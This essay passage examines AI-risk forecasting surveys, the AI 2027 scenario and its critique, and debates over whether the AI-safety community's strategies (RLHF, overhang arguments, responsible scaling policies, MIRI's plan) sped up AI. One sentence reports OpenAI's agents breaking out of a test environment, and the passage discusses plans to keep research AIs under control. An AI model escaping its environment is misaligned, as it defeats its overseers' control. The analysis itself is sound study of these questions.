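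Blake couldn't consistently expect to move very far either. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to later putting it at 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The search for cruxes was therefore bound to look disappointing for people this far apart, and it would have been surprising to find a single question that was likely to bring them together.

Among the questions that events would settle by 2030, the sceptics expected to learn most from whether superforecasters would become more worried, and the concerned group from whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Each group mainly trusted people on its own side, though it is sensible to learn from people who reason well. The median sceptic wouldn't change their estimate at all if the alignment researchers halved theirs.

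The groups were closer on a longer timescale. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant a 40% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. They disagreed most about speed. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

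They also disagreed about how far to trust a long theoretical argument, as Hanson and Yudkowsky had. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, one reader suggested that anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to rely on theory, while a sceptic can point to history. Another reader agreed that this probably explained the disagreement, but answered that an argument's failure to persuade clever people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that it isn't good enough. Both points are reasonable, but the sceptics earned those records mainly on questions about the next year or two, so the records are weak evidence of how well they judge theories about 2100.

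Better questions might still help. For *Conditional Trees*, researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, and developed 75 questions whose answers were meant to change people's views of AI risk. Eight superforecasters then judged how much they would learn from the answers. By their estimates, the average new question about 2030 was nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. But nobody has yet shown that the answers reduce disagreement.

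### What the expert panel now predicts

Since 2025 the institute has also surveyed a much larger group every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its first full report, aims to record what computer scientists, economists, other experts and the public expect from AI, and why. One survey that year included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and about 1,000 members of the public.

An early mistake shows how much the meaning of a forecast depends on the wording of the question. The panel had read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and the institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid version a 23% chance. *A major flaw* (2025) pointed out that the survey had instead asked what share of the panel would choose each description at the end of 2030. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it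 rapid. The institute corrected its report, and a reader commenting on its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, thanked the blogger titotal for explaining the error in full.

In spring 2026 the panel again answered a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8 and farming at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of people who took both surveys. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the two averages moved closer together, although the groups had not been debating each other. Three-quarters of the participants changed their answer by one level or less.

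Superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than the experts do. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. The superforecasters also predicted that in 2028 an AI would first succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The experts predicted 2030. Both dates may be too late, since by the end of 2026 the best systems often finished tasks that would take such a person a day or more.

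The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts that a panel of experts and superforecasters made in May and June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 if it progresses slowly up to 2030, and a 10% chance if it progresses rapidly. For a smaller disaster by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, experts gave 62% and superforecasters 70%.

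On a question closer to policy, the survey's experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count as restricting a first release, because Anthropic had already released them, but the panel had foreseen roughly the right kind of event.

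### Training, teams and tables of evidence

Researchers have tested some forecasting methods much more rigorously than any method of choosing a strategy. The largest tests come from the Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led at the University of Pennsylvania. It competed in a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, on questions such as whether a government would fall or a treaty would pass. The project randomly assigned volunteers to take a short course in probability or not, and to work alone or in teams, so any differences between the groups were probably due to the methods.

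Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that forecasters who took a training course of less than an hour had Brier scores 6 to 11% better than untrained ones. This is a modest gain. For events that do happen, improving a score of 0.20 by a tenth is equivalent to giving them a 58% chance instead of 55%. The project gained more by putting its most accurate forecasters together in teams. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that these superforecasters could distinguish what would happen from what wouldn't 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Part of that advantage comes from selecting the best forecasters, so a group can't expect to match it through training.

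Intelligence agencies also teach methods for weighing evidence. The best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. An analyst lists the possible explanations along the top of a table and the evidence down the side, marks whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. The table is supposed to prevent people from collecting support for what they already believe.

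Experiments on the analysis of competing hypotheses are discouraging. Paul Lehner and colleagues found in 2008 that the method reduced confirmation bias only in people with no professional experience of analysis. In 2018 David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami asked analysts to judge how likely several hypotheses were, on a problem with a known correct answer. Analysts who had just learned the method were better at recognising useful information than those who used no particular method, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. Simple arithmetic helped much more. When the researchers adjusted each person's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across people, the error fell by 61%.

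The table records only whether evidence fits an explanation, not how strongly it favours one explanation over another. Strategists who list considerations for and against a plan can easily make the same mistake. These studies are small and none involved AI strategy, but they show that a method can look careful without improving judgement. Averaging has the better record, both in this experiment and in the 2022 tournament.

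### *AI 2027*

Scenario writing is a less formal way to forecast. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes AI development month by month until machines take over AI research and become superintelligent. The team wrote about one period, asked what would most plausibly happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 exercises in which people played companies and governments, and got comments from more than 100 people.

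Kokotajlo had some reason to trust the method, because in a similar story he wrote in 2021 about the years up to 2026, he anticipated much of the rise of chatbots. But readers can learn little from a story about how likely the whole sequence of events is, so the team also published models of when AI would be able to do the work of the best programmers.

In June 2025 titotal published a long critique of these models. One of them started from the length of the software tasks that AI could complete, and allowed each doubling of that length to take about 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $T$ months, infinitely many doublings take

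$$T + 0.9T + 0.81T + \dots = 10T.$$

With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the curve reaches infinity after 45 months, whatever AI can do at the start. Suppose AI can now complete 15-minute tasks and needs to reach tasks that take a working month, or about 167 hours. The model's forecast is 28 months. If AI could now complete only 15-second tasks, the forecast would be 36 months. Starting with tasks 60 times shorter therefore delays the result by only eight months, compared with nearly 27 if the doubling time were constant. titotal also argued that the curve fitted past progress badly, and that a graph the team had shared did not match the team's own model.

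Eli Lifland, the co-author most responsible for the forecasts, accepted several of the criticisms and corrected the model. But he still thought the doublings might speed up, because someone who can complete a two-year project needs few new skills for a four-year one. This is plausible, but the data could not confirm it, so the model's dates mostly reflected the team's intuition. Lifland also argued that people have to plan around some estimate, and that ignoring a rough model does not give them a better one. titotal preferred plans that work over a wide range of dates.

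In early 2026 the *AI 2027* team graded its predictions for 2025. It judged that the quantities it could measure had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the other predictions were roughly on track. At that pace, the 32 months from publication to the end of 2027 would become 49, and the story would end around May 2029. This is a respectable result for such a specific forecast, even though the team was grading itself. But 2025 was easier to predict than the later parts of the story, which cover what superintelligent AI would want and how governments would respond. Accurate benchmark forecasts do little to support those predictions. The team's next scenario, *AI 2040*, used the same style of writing to recommend a plan, which is even harder to grade.

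### From forecasts to choices

Good short-range forecasts are quickly becoming easy to get, because AI can now make them. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found no statistically significant difference between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who has worked with one of the companies building these systems, says that language models are now close to the best human forecasters. A year earlier, he had written that they could not compete.

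A strategist could therefore ask thousands of questions that SI could never have afforded to put to a team of experts. But choosing a plan requires conditional forecasts of what will happen if somebody adopts it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts expect the systems to improve gradually.

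Even an accurate conditional forecast can point to the wrong policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that AI is the dangerous kind and a 70% chance that it is fairly safe. A safety law would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 8% in the first case and from 2% to 1% in the second. Frightening accidents make politicians much more likely to pass the law if AI is dangerous, with a chance of 80% compared with 10% if it is safe. The correct conditional forecasts are then

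$$P(\text{catastrophe}\mid\text{law}) = \frac{0.24 \times 8\% + 0.07 \times 1\%}{0.31} \approx 6.4\%$$

and

$$P(\text{catastrophe}\mid\text{no law}) = \frac{0.06 \times 10\% + 0.63 \times 2\%}{0.69} \approx 2.7\%.$$

The law seems to more than double the risk, although it reduces the risk in both cases. This is because its passage is a sign that AI is dangerous, and the forecasters correctly took this into account.

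Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the participants in *Roots of Disagreement* were mostly describing the kind of world in which an event would happen, so their forecasts don't show whether the event itself would help. The same is true of the expert panel's estimates for slow and rapid progress. A world with rapid progress may differ in other ways, so the estimates don't imply that slowing AI down would cut the risk from 10% to 2%.

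To tell whether one event would cause another or is only a sign of it, forecasters would need something like the random assignment in the Good Judgment Project, but nobody can randomly assign superpowers to sign a treaty or to race. Some of the disagreement is also about definitions and moral judgements rather than facts. *Why They Disagree*, a study of debates about AI risk on a popular podcast, separates these from factual and causal premises. Two people could agree on every forecast about a ten-year delay in AI and still disagree about whether to let people die of diseases that AI might have cured without the delay.

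## Did the strategies the community acted on help or harm?

By 2026 the community had acted on several of its strategies and could judge them by their results. Some of the harshest verdicts came from insiders. Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, published a series of essays that summer about the previous decade of alignment research. The plan had been to advance alignment faster than AI capabilities. Ngo argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that the people supposedly following it mostly did the reverse.

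Ngo calls this "pessimization", a tendency to bring about the opposite of one's stated goal. He doesn't claim to know that faster AI has been bad for the world, because he no longer trusts himself to reason about consequences on that scale. But he argues that nobody should trust such people with great power, or trust a community that fails to hold them to account.

### How the companies got started

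Outsiders had already made a similar charge, for example in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024). Landau-Taylor makes it more fully in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025). He argues that the community convinced ambitious people that superintelligence was possible and immensely powerful, and that those people then set out to build it.

People with ties to the community helped to fund, found and staff DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met one of its founders at a Singularity Institute event, and Jaan Tallinn also invested early. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and months later they helped to found OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI, and Holden Karnofsky joined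 its board in return. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela left OpenAI in 2021 to start Anthropic, citing ideas about alignment. Until about 2022, the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, also helped these companies to recruit.

Landau-Taylor says that people foresaw this. In 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, one of them the head of MIRI, whether raising awareness of the danger of AI might inspire people to build it. Both agreed that it might, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh that risk. Wei Dai had raised much the same worry in 2011, when he listed ways that work on Friendly AI could help unfriendly AI arrive first.

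These connections show that the community helped the companies. They don't show how much later the same technology would have arrived without that help.

### Safety research that improved the product

Ngo's most detailed evidence concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. The alignment researchers Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike worked on it as a step towards supervising AIs whose output is too complicated for people to check unaided. RLHF also made language models much more useful.

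At OpenAI this work led to InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions. John Schulman's team then built WebGPT, which could search the internet. Schulman presented it partly as an alignment project, because a model that can look things up might be more honest, and several researchers who cared about safety joined him. Someone who had been on the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT reused many of WebGPT's methods and, as Ngo understands it, much of its code.

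Amodei led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 processors. He argued, among other things, that safety researchers needed a model good enough to discuss human values with. Irving had supported this approach, and then moved to DeepMind, where he helped start the company's first large language model in 2020. He also led the work on a chatbot trained with human feedback. Demis Hassabis had expected this method to be too simple, but later said that DeepMind had needed it to build a real chatbot. Anthropic's first paper described training a general-purpose assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly. Ngo finds this absurd, because Anthropic had to create the assistant before aligning it.

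Christiano has defended his part in this, saying he thinks ChatGPT would have had about the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead of using RLHF. Ngo responds that OpenAI found raters preferred the output of a small InstructGPT model to that of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times larger. Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, pointed out that OpenAI had trained the small model to please raters, so the comparison probably overstates how good it was. RLHF clearly helped, but this evidence doesn't show whether it brought ChatGPT forward by months or hardly at all.

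Christiano's case also shows that a good forecast is little reason to trust a strategy. He expected AI to improve more gradually than Yudkowsky did, and thought companies might reach human-level AI without any fundamental new insight into intelligence. Ngo believes events have supported Christiano on both points. But Christiano worked at OpenAI, and people took his accuracy as a reason to trust the company's plans, including some he privately opposed.

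### Arguments that could justify almost anything

Ngo also tries to explain how thoughtful people came to do this. In one pattern, which he calls "jumping down the slippery slope", people think an outcome is so inevitable that it hardly matters if they contribute to it, and so they hasten it. His main example is the email in which Sam Altman first suggested OpenAI to Musk. Altman wrote that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first.

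Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI had a similar problem. Donors had pledged $1 billion, so the grant looked like a 3% share, too little to change much about the company except who sat on its board. But OpenAI reportedly received only $133 million in donations, so the grant's real share was about 23%.

Another popular argument was about "overhangs". If researchers leave an easy improvement undone, someone may later make it all at once, and AI will jump ahead before anyone is ready. Making the improvement now will make later progress steadier. Christiano similarly argued that companies should already be spending heavily by the time AI becomes transformative, because they would then have less room to increase spending suddenly.

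The argument assumes that better software doesn't make hardware grow faster. Suppose, as an invented example, that a dangerous AI needs 10,000 times today's effective computing power, which is the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A clever trick makes the software ten times more efficient, so hardware has to supply the remaining factor of 1,000. If hardware grows fourfold each year regardless, this takes five years whether somebody finds the trick now or in the fourth year, and finding it now avoids a tenfold jump just before the end. But the trick also makes better products, which attract investors. If their money raises hardware growth to sixfold a year, the dangerous AI arrives after 3.9 years.

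Investors did respond, and Ngo cites an estimate that AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. He also noticed that people working on AI safety found reasons to speed up every input to AI in turn, from algorithms to visas for researchers, and always assumed that some other input would hold progress back. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which studies how to supervise AIs more capable than their supervisors, disputes much of Ngo's essay but agrees that the arguments about overhangs look bad or half-baked in retrospect.

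These mistakes lasted because people, including Ngo by his own account, were reluctant to criticise the powerful. He recently found that he had once downvoted a post criticising the companies, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. He also believed Altman's claim that faster progress on algorithms would reduce the hardware overhang, and realised that Altman had misled him only when he heard about plans to raise enormous sums for new chip factories.

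Much of this rests on Ngo's memory and his reading of other people's motives, and he did not show most of those people the essays in advance. He has withdrawn an accusation about Amodei's decision to publish research on how models improve with scale. The grants and papers are on record, however, and they support the outline of his story, apart from his claims about motives.

### Would it have happened anyway?

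One reply is that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, and that telling people AI will be powerful is bound to make some of them race, either because they don't believe the warnings or because they think they have to win to make AI safe. If so, the bad ratio of capabilities to safety may not mean that anyone made a mistake. A critic would have to find an alternative that was available at the time and would have produced a better ratio.

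Ngo rejects the view that only OpenAI could have started the rush to build large language models, because computing power was getting cheaper for everybody. So the community's contribution is best measured by how much sooner these models arrived because of it. Estimates of that are guesses, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the community.

But the excuse that someone else would have done it is flawed. Suppose any one of three companies can start a race. If one holds back, the race starts on schedule because the other two carry on. If all three hold back, it starts two years later. Each company can truthfully say its own restraint would achieve nothing, even though together they made the race start two years earlier. The actual companies were OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and some key people at each said they were working on alignment. They could at least have talked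 to each other. Ngo suggests that people should choose as if they were deciding for a much wider group than themselves, which would rule out this excuse.

The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team gave the most substantial defence. He recognised himself in the story and thought he would have made most of Christiano's choices. He said that if those choices had made things worse, he should change what he works on. But he thought Ngo had assumed that the benefits were close to zero. He pointed out that AIs capable of doing a lot of damage mostly refrain from it, write out their reasoning in ordinary language that people can monitor, and are useful for fuzzy tasks such as investigating the behaviour of other AIs. He gave some of the credit to the decision to build AI out of language models. He also argued that any real progress on alignment will make AI easier to sell, so commercial side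 effects alone were not a reason to condemn the research.

Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected but thought most of this was luck. Neither of them could show how much was luck rather than skill, so the defence shows only that the benefits might be large. On the evidence so far, the harm from faster development is easier to trace than the benefit from safer models, partly because a product launch is easier to document than an accident that was avoided.

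The record also leaves out people who held back. A researcher at the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague recalled a retreat in early 2023 where the group discussed giving language models room to think before answering, and software that would let them act as agents. Both looked like easy ways to make AI more capable, so the group published nothing about them and worked on theory. It got almost no credit for this, and for several years had trouble raising money and keeping staff. Careful people therefore tend to drop out of view when they hold back. Daniel Kokotajlo, the best-known example of integrity in Ngo's essay, became famous by leaving OpenAI, which he could not have done if he had been more cautious and never joined.

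### Would slowing down have helped?

Landau-Taylor expects the community to repeat its mistake with governments. He argues that if campaigners convince the United States that AI is the key to the future, it will develop AI for the military, as it has done with other powerful technologies for a century. He also sees no reason to think extra time will lead to wiser decisions. In his view, American institutions have been getting worse, so a delay could easily mean that superintelligence arrives when they are less competent. He would rather improve institutions in general, which would be useful whenever AI arrives.

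A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* replied that most people who want to buy time want it for technical research, which accumulates even while governments decline. This is a good reply if the research is making progress. A member of Lightcone's staff doubted that it was, and guessed that even if he had 100 years and could build up a new field himself, his chance of success would be perhaps 25%. Someone else listed six advances from the past decade and thought they would be a good start for an ordinary science that had a century to work. He added that total spending on AI safety over 20 years was probably less than one year's budget at the physics laboratory CERN, about €1.2 billion.

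A delay would also let people learn from accidents that fall short of catastrophe. Landau-Taylor is right that a delay helps little unless somebody uses it, but he concludes too quickly that nobody would.

His warning about governments hasn't come true in the simple form he gave it. The Trump administration, which took office shortly before his article appeared, openly opposed "AI safety" and cancelled several policies that the community had welcomed. Campaigners had not persuaded it of their view of AI, so his prediction about what happens when they persuade a government remains largely untested.

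Landau-Taylor also describes how the rationalists stopped believing they were specially competent. The movement had promised that training in better thinking would make people extremely capable in every area of life, and the Center for Applied Rationality tried to develop the techniques. By about 2017, he says, most members had concluded that the training did not work this well and had quietly dropped the idea. This matters because one argument for letting the community guide AI was that its members would make better decisions than other people.

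### Did MIRI's plan fail gracefully?

Ngo is kinder to the early rationalists. He admires how clearly they discussed advanced AI when hardly any academics would, and blames Open Philanthropy for giving most of its money to more prestigious institutions. Its first grant to MIRI, in 2016, was $500,000. In 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million, compared with almost $10 million for university groups and $30 million for OpenAI. Karnofsky had earlier dismissed MIRI largely because few respected experts endorsed it. Ngo thinks Karnofsky then made a very similar mistake by letting people who did not yet take the danger seriously decide which research deserved support.

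Dai replied that Ngo gave too little weight to how bad people in general are at strategy and philosophy, and that MIRI was no exception. MIRI had planned to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team that might include only one philosopher. Dai argued that a larger grant in 2016 would have paid for an attempt at this plan.

Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Dai replied that MIRI had stated the plan in about 2013 and, as far as he could find, had not clearly retracted it until much later. Someone who worked there from 2015 to 2017 had also told him that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards general AI. Dai granted that by 2016 MIRI was moving to a more limited design, an AI that would carry out one decisive task, but he didn't think this affected his point much.

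Ngo's main defence of MIRI's plan was that, if it failed, it would have done so without producing anything dangerous. MIRI intended to start with agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent should reason and act. If the theory proved too hard, the project would stop there. If it succeeded, MIRI would understand intelligence much better before deciding what to build. OpenAI, by contrast, spent huge sums building systems that nobody understood. MIRI also kept most of its research private for a time in case it helped others build AI.

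The theory did prove too hard in the time available, and the research seems to have done little harm. But that doesn't show whether the later steps would have been safe. In 2012 Karnofsky put the risk of disaster above 90% even if the Singularity Institute completed its design and had experts check it. If MIRI had a 5% chance of getting that far, the overall risk was roughly 4.5%, and the plan was fairly safe because it would probably fail early. Ngo could answer that a successful theory would have lowered the 90%. That is possible, but Dai's complaint is that a small group would have had to judge for itself whether its philosophy was good enough.

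MIRI's influence outside research was more harmful than its research. A MIRI event brought DeepMind's founders together with Thiel, and MIRI's arguments helped inspire OpenAI. Publicity for a plan can start a race to build advanced AI even if the plan itself fails without doing much harm.

Ngo found Dai's scepticism frustrating because it could apply to nearly any plan, and he didn't see what it implied for the particular errors in his essay. Dai said he used this scepticism only to decide where to look for specific mistakes. It had led him to criticise MIRI's plan when most of LessWrong supported it, and later to turn down a chance to invest in Anthropic. Dai's record as a critic is good, but critics have the advantage of not having to propose a plan that works.

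### What became of the plan for 2024

More recent plans gave companies a larger role. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts from that April, describes what its author understood the plan to be in mid-2024. It had three steps:

1. Buy time, mainly through promises by companies to stop if their models became too dangerous.
2. Build AIs that can do useful research, and keep them under control well enough to use them.
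3. Use their work to solve the remaining technical and political problems before anyone builds superintelligence.

The plan assumed that nobody could stop AI development soon, and that people couldn't solve alignment in time without help from AI. The safety methods only had to hold for models able to double or triple the speed of research, not for a superintelligence. The third step got the least attention, and many people hoped to improvise it. A Lightcone employee commented that the plan was really that of the people around Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and that Lightcone had worked to keep other plans alive.

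The first step, getting companies to make voluntary safety promises, went badly. The author had helped write the original proposal for these promises, known as responsible scaling policies. Under these policies, a company would test each new model for dangerous abilities and halt if it found them and lacked adequate protections. Anthropic adopted the first one, and other companies followed with weaker versions, many of which never mention withdrawing a model. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. *Have we already lost?* concludes that voluntary promises by individual companies are unlikely to hold.

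A promise to stop is easy to keep while the dangerous abilities are years away, but much harder once they are close and competitors are still going. It is therefore unsurprising that a company under commercial pressure dropped the promise when it began to matter, whatever its founders believe. The policies were still useful because they gave companies a reason to set up tests that outsiders can now ask about.

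Other parts of the plan had problems too. AI advanced so quickly that the author couldn't rule out nearly complete automation of programming by 2028. None of the ambitious research programmes, such as the attempt to read a model's thoughts from its inner workings, had produced a major success. The author also estimated that Anthropic employed more than half of the field's talent, weighted by skill. A commenter called this an exaggeration because many safety organisations are independent, but others said that technical researchers outside the big companies struggle to study behaviour that appears only in the largest models.

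The author's answer to the title's question was still no. *Have we already lost?* lists several reasons for hope:

- Hardly anyone wants to die because of a misaligned AI, and the American public distrusts both AI and large technology companies.
- Government safety institutes and most company safety teams have survived, and many have grown.
- Improvised safety methods have kept working on more capable models than some people expected.
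- Anthropic has caught up with OpenAI, which makes plans that depend on a careful company being in the lead more plausible.
- Real examples of danger have made the subject easier to discuss than it was in 2024.

Some of this is less convincing now. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment that July, Ngo took such incidents as evidence against the claim that technical safety was in good shape. Anthropic's success is also on both lists, as a source of hope and as a danger to the community's independence. Whether it helps or harms depends mainly on what the company does with its lead, which is harder to predict now that the company has weakened its promises.

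### Who caused the gains?

In 2025, Luke Muehlhauser gave a more positive account of the field's work. He listed concrete progress on the worst risks from AI: the network of government AI safety institutes, the European Union's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI, AI companies' safety policies, export controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them, and some technical research. He credited dozens of people who had worked on these for years, mostly out of public view, but added that writings about AI risk had influenced many of them.

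Muehlhauser called the list arguable, and the community's share in each item varies a good deal.

| Gain | The community's part | Other causes and later history |
|---|---|---|
| Government safety institutes | It supplied some of the staff, including Irving, who joined the British one | Governments paid for them, and most still exist |
| Company safety policies | METR worked with Anthropic on the first | Rivals adopted weaker versions, and Anthropic later loosened its own |
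| Chip export controls | Some members argued for them | The US also wanted to hold back China's armed forces |
| EU code of practice | Some of its policy groups advise on AI law | The EU's AI Act required a code in any case |

The community can most easily claim credit for the safety policies, which might not exist in anything like their present form without METR, but they have also weakened the most. It deserves less credit for the export controls, which have lasted better because a powerful government had its own reasons to want them. The controls may not even be a gain, since members who favour a treaty with China worry about making the race more hostile.

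Claims that the community helped and claims that it did harm should meet the same standard of proof. If ChatGPT would have appeared without the community, governments might also have set up safety institutes without it once they had seen ChatGPT. If the community deserves credit for the institutes because its members staffed them, it also deserves blame for the companies its members founded. By that standard, its influence has been large in both directions. The companies now spend far more than the institutes, so the acceleration of AI is probably the bigger effect, but whether it was also the more important one depends on whether the safety work will work when it is needed.

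### The culture behind the choices

Sociologists and other outside researchers have asked how the community forms its beliefs. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined how this happens in online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other, and that this has merged overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, the distant future and existential risk into a single community. Its members carry its ideas into companies, universities and government.

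A study of this kind can show how a belief spreads, but not whether it is false. Physicists also recruit students and train them to think like physicists. But experiments regularly prove physicists wrong, whereas AI strategists get little feedback, so a closed community is more dangerous for them. Outsiders signed the July 2026 statement, which makes it less likely that the concern is only a product of the community's culture, but doesn't show that any particular strategy is right.

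Funding is another source of uniformity. For years most of the field's money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, which gave on Open Philanthropy's advice. One critic estimated that Good Ventures still provided about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced in 2024. Muehlhauser disputed this, particularly for his own team. He confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy, but said that other donors had millions available and that there were too few promising projects. The critic thought the projects were scarce partly because people on the right had learned not to expect support. Either way, the field had few conservative allies when a hostile Republican administration took office in 2025.

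Ngo thinks the field conformed too much, which sounds like the opposite of insularity. In his view, it conformed first to rich technology founders and then to academic machine learning, and gave up its own way of thinking in return for status. He wants small groups to aim for deep scientific theories, even if other researchers take decades to recognise their value. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team warned that this would make the field less healthy. He argued that people easily mistake an intellectual fad for progress when they have no practical tests, and that Ngo was overrating his own ability to tell the difference.

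The same people can be both insulated from outside critics and under pressure to conform. A researcher may hear about AI risk from a few websites, get a grant from the one large funder and then take a job at Anthropic, where colleagues share the same background and have the same reasons not to criticise their employer. Some rationalists have reacted to the growth of the field by becoming more dismissive of mainstream research. One researcher advised himself that anyone who thinks the mainstream approach is wrong should demonstrate it or do the work better, because turning an idea into an experiment is also one of the main ways to discover that it is mistaken.
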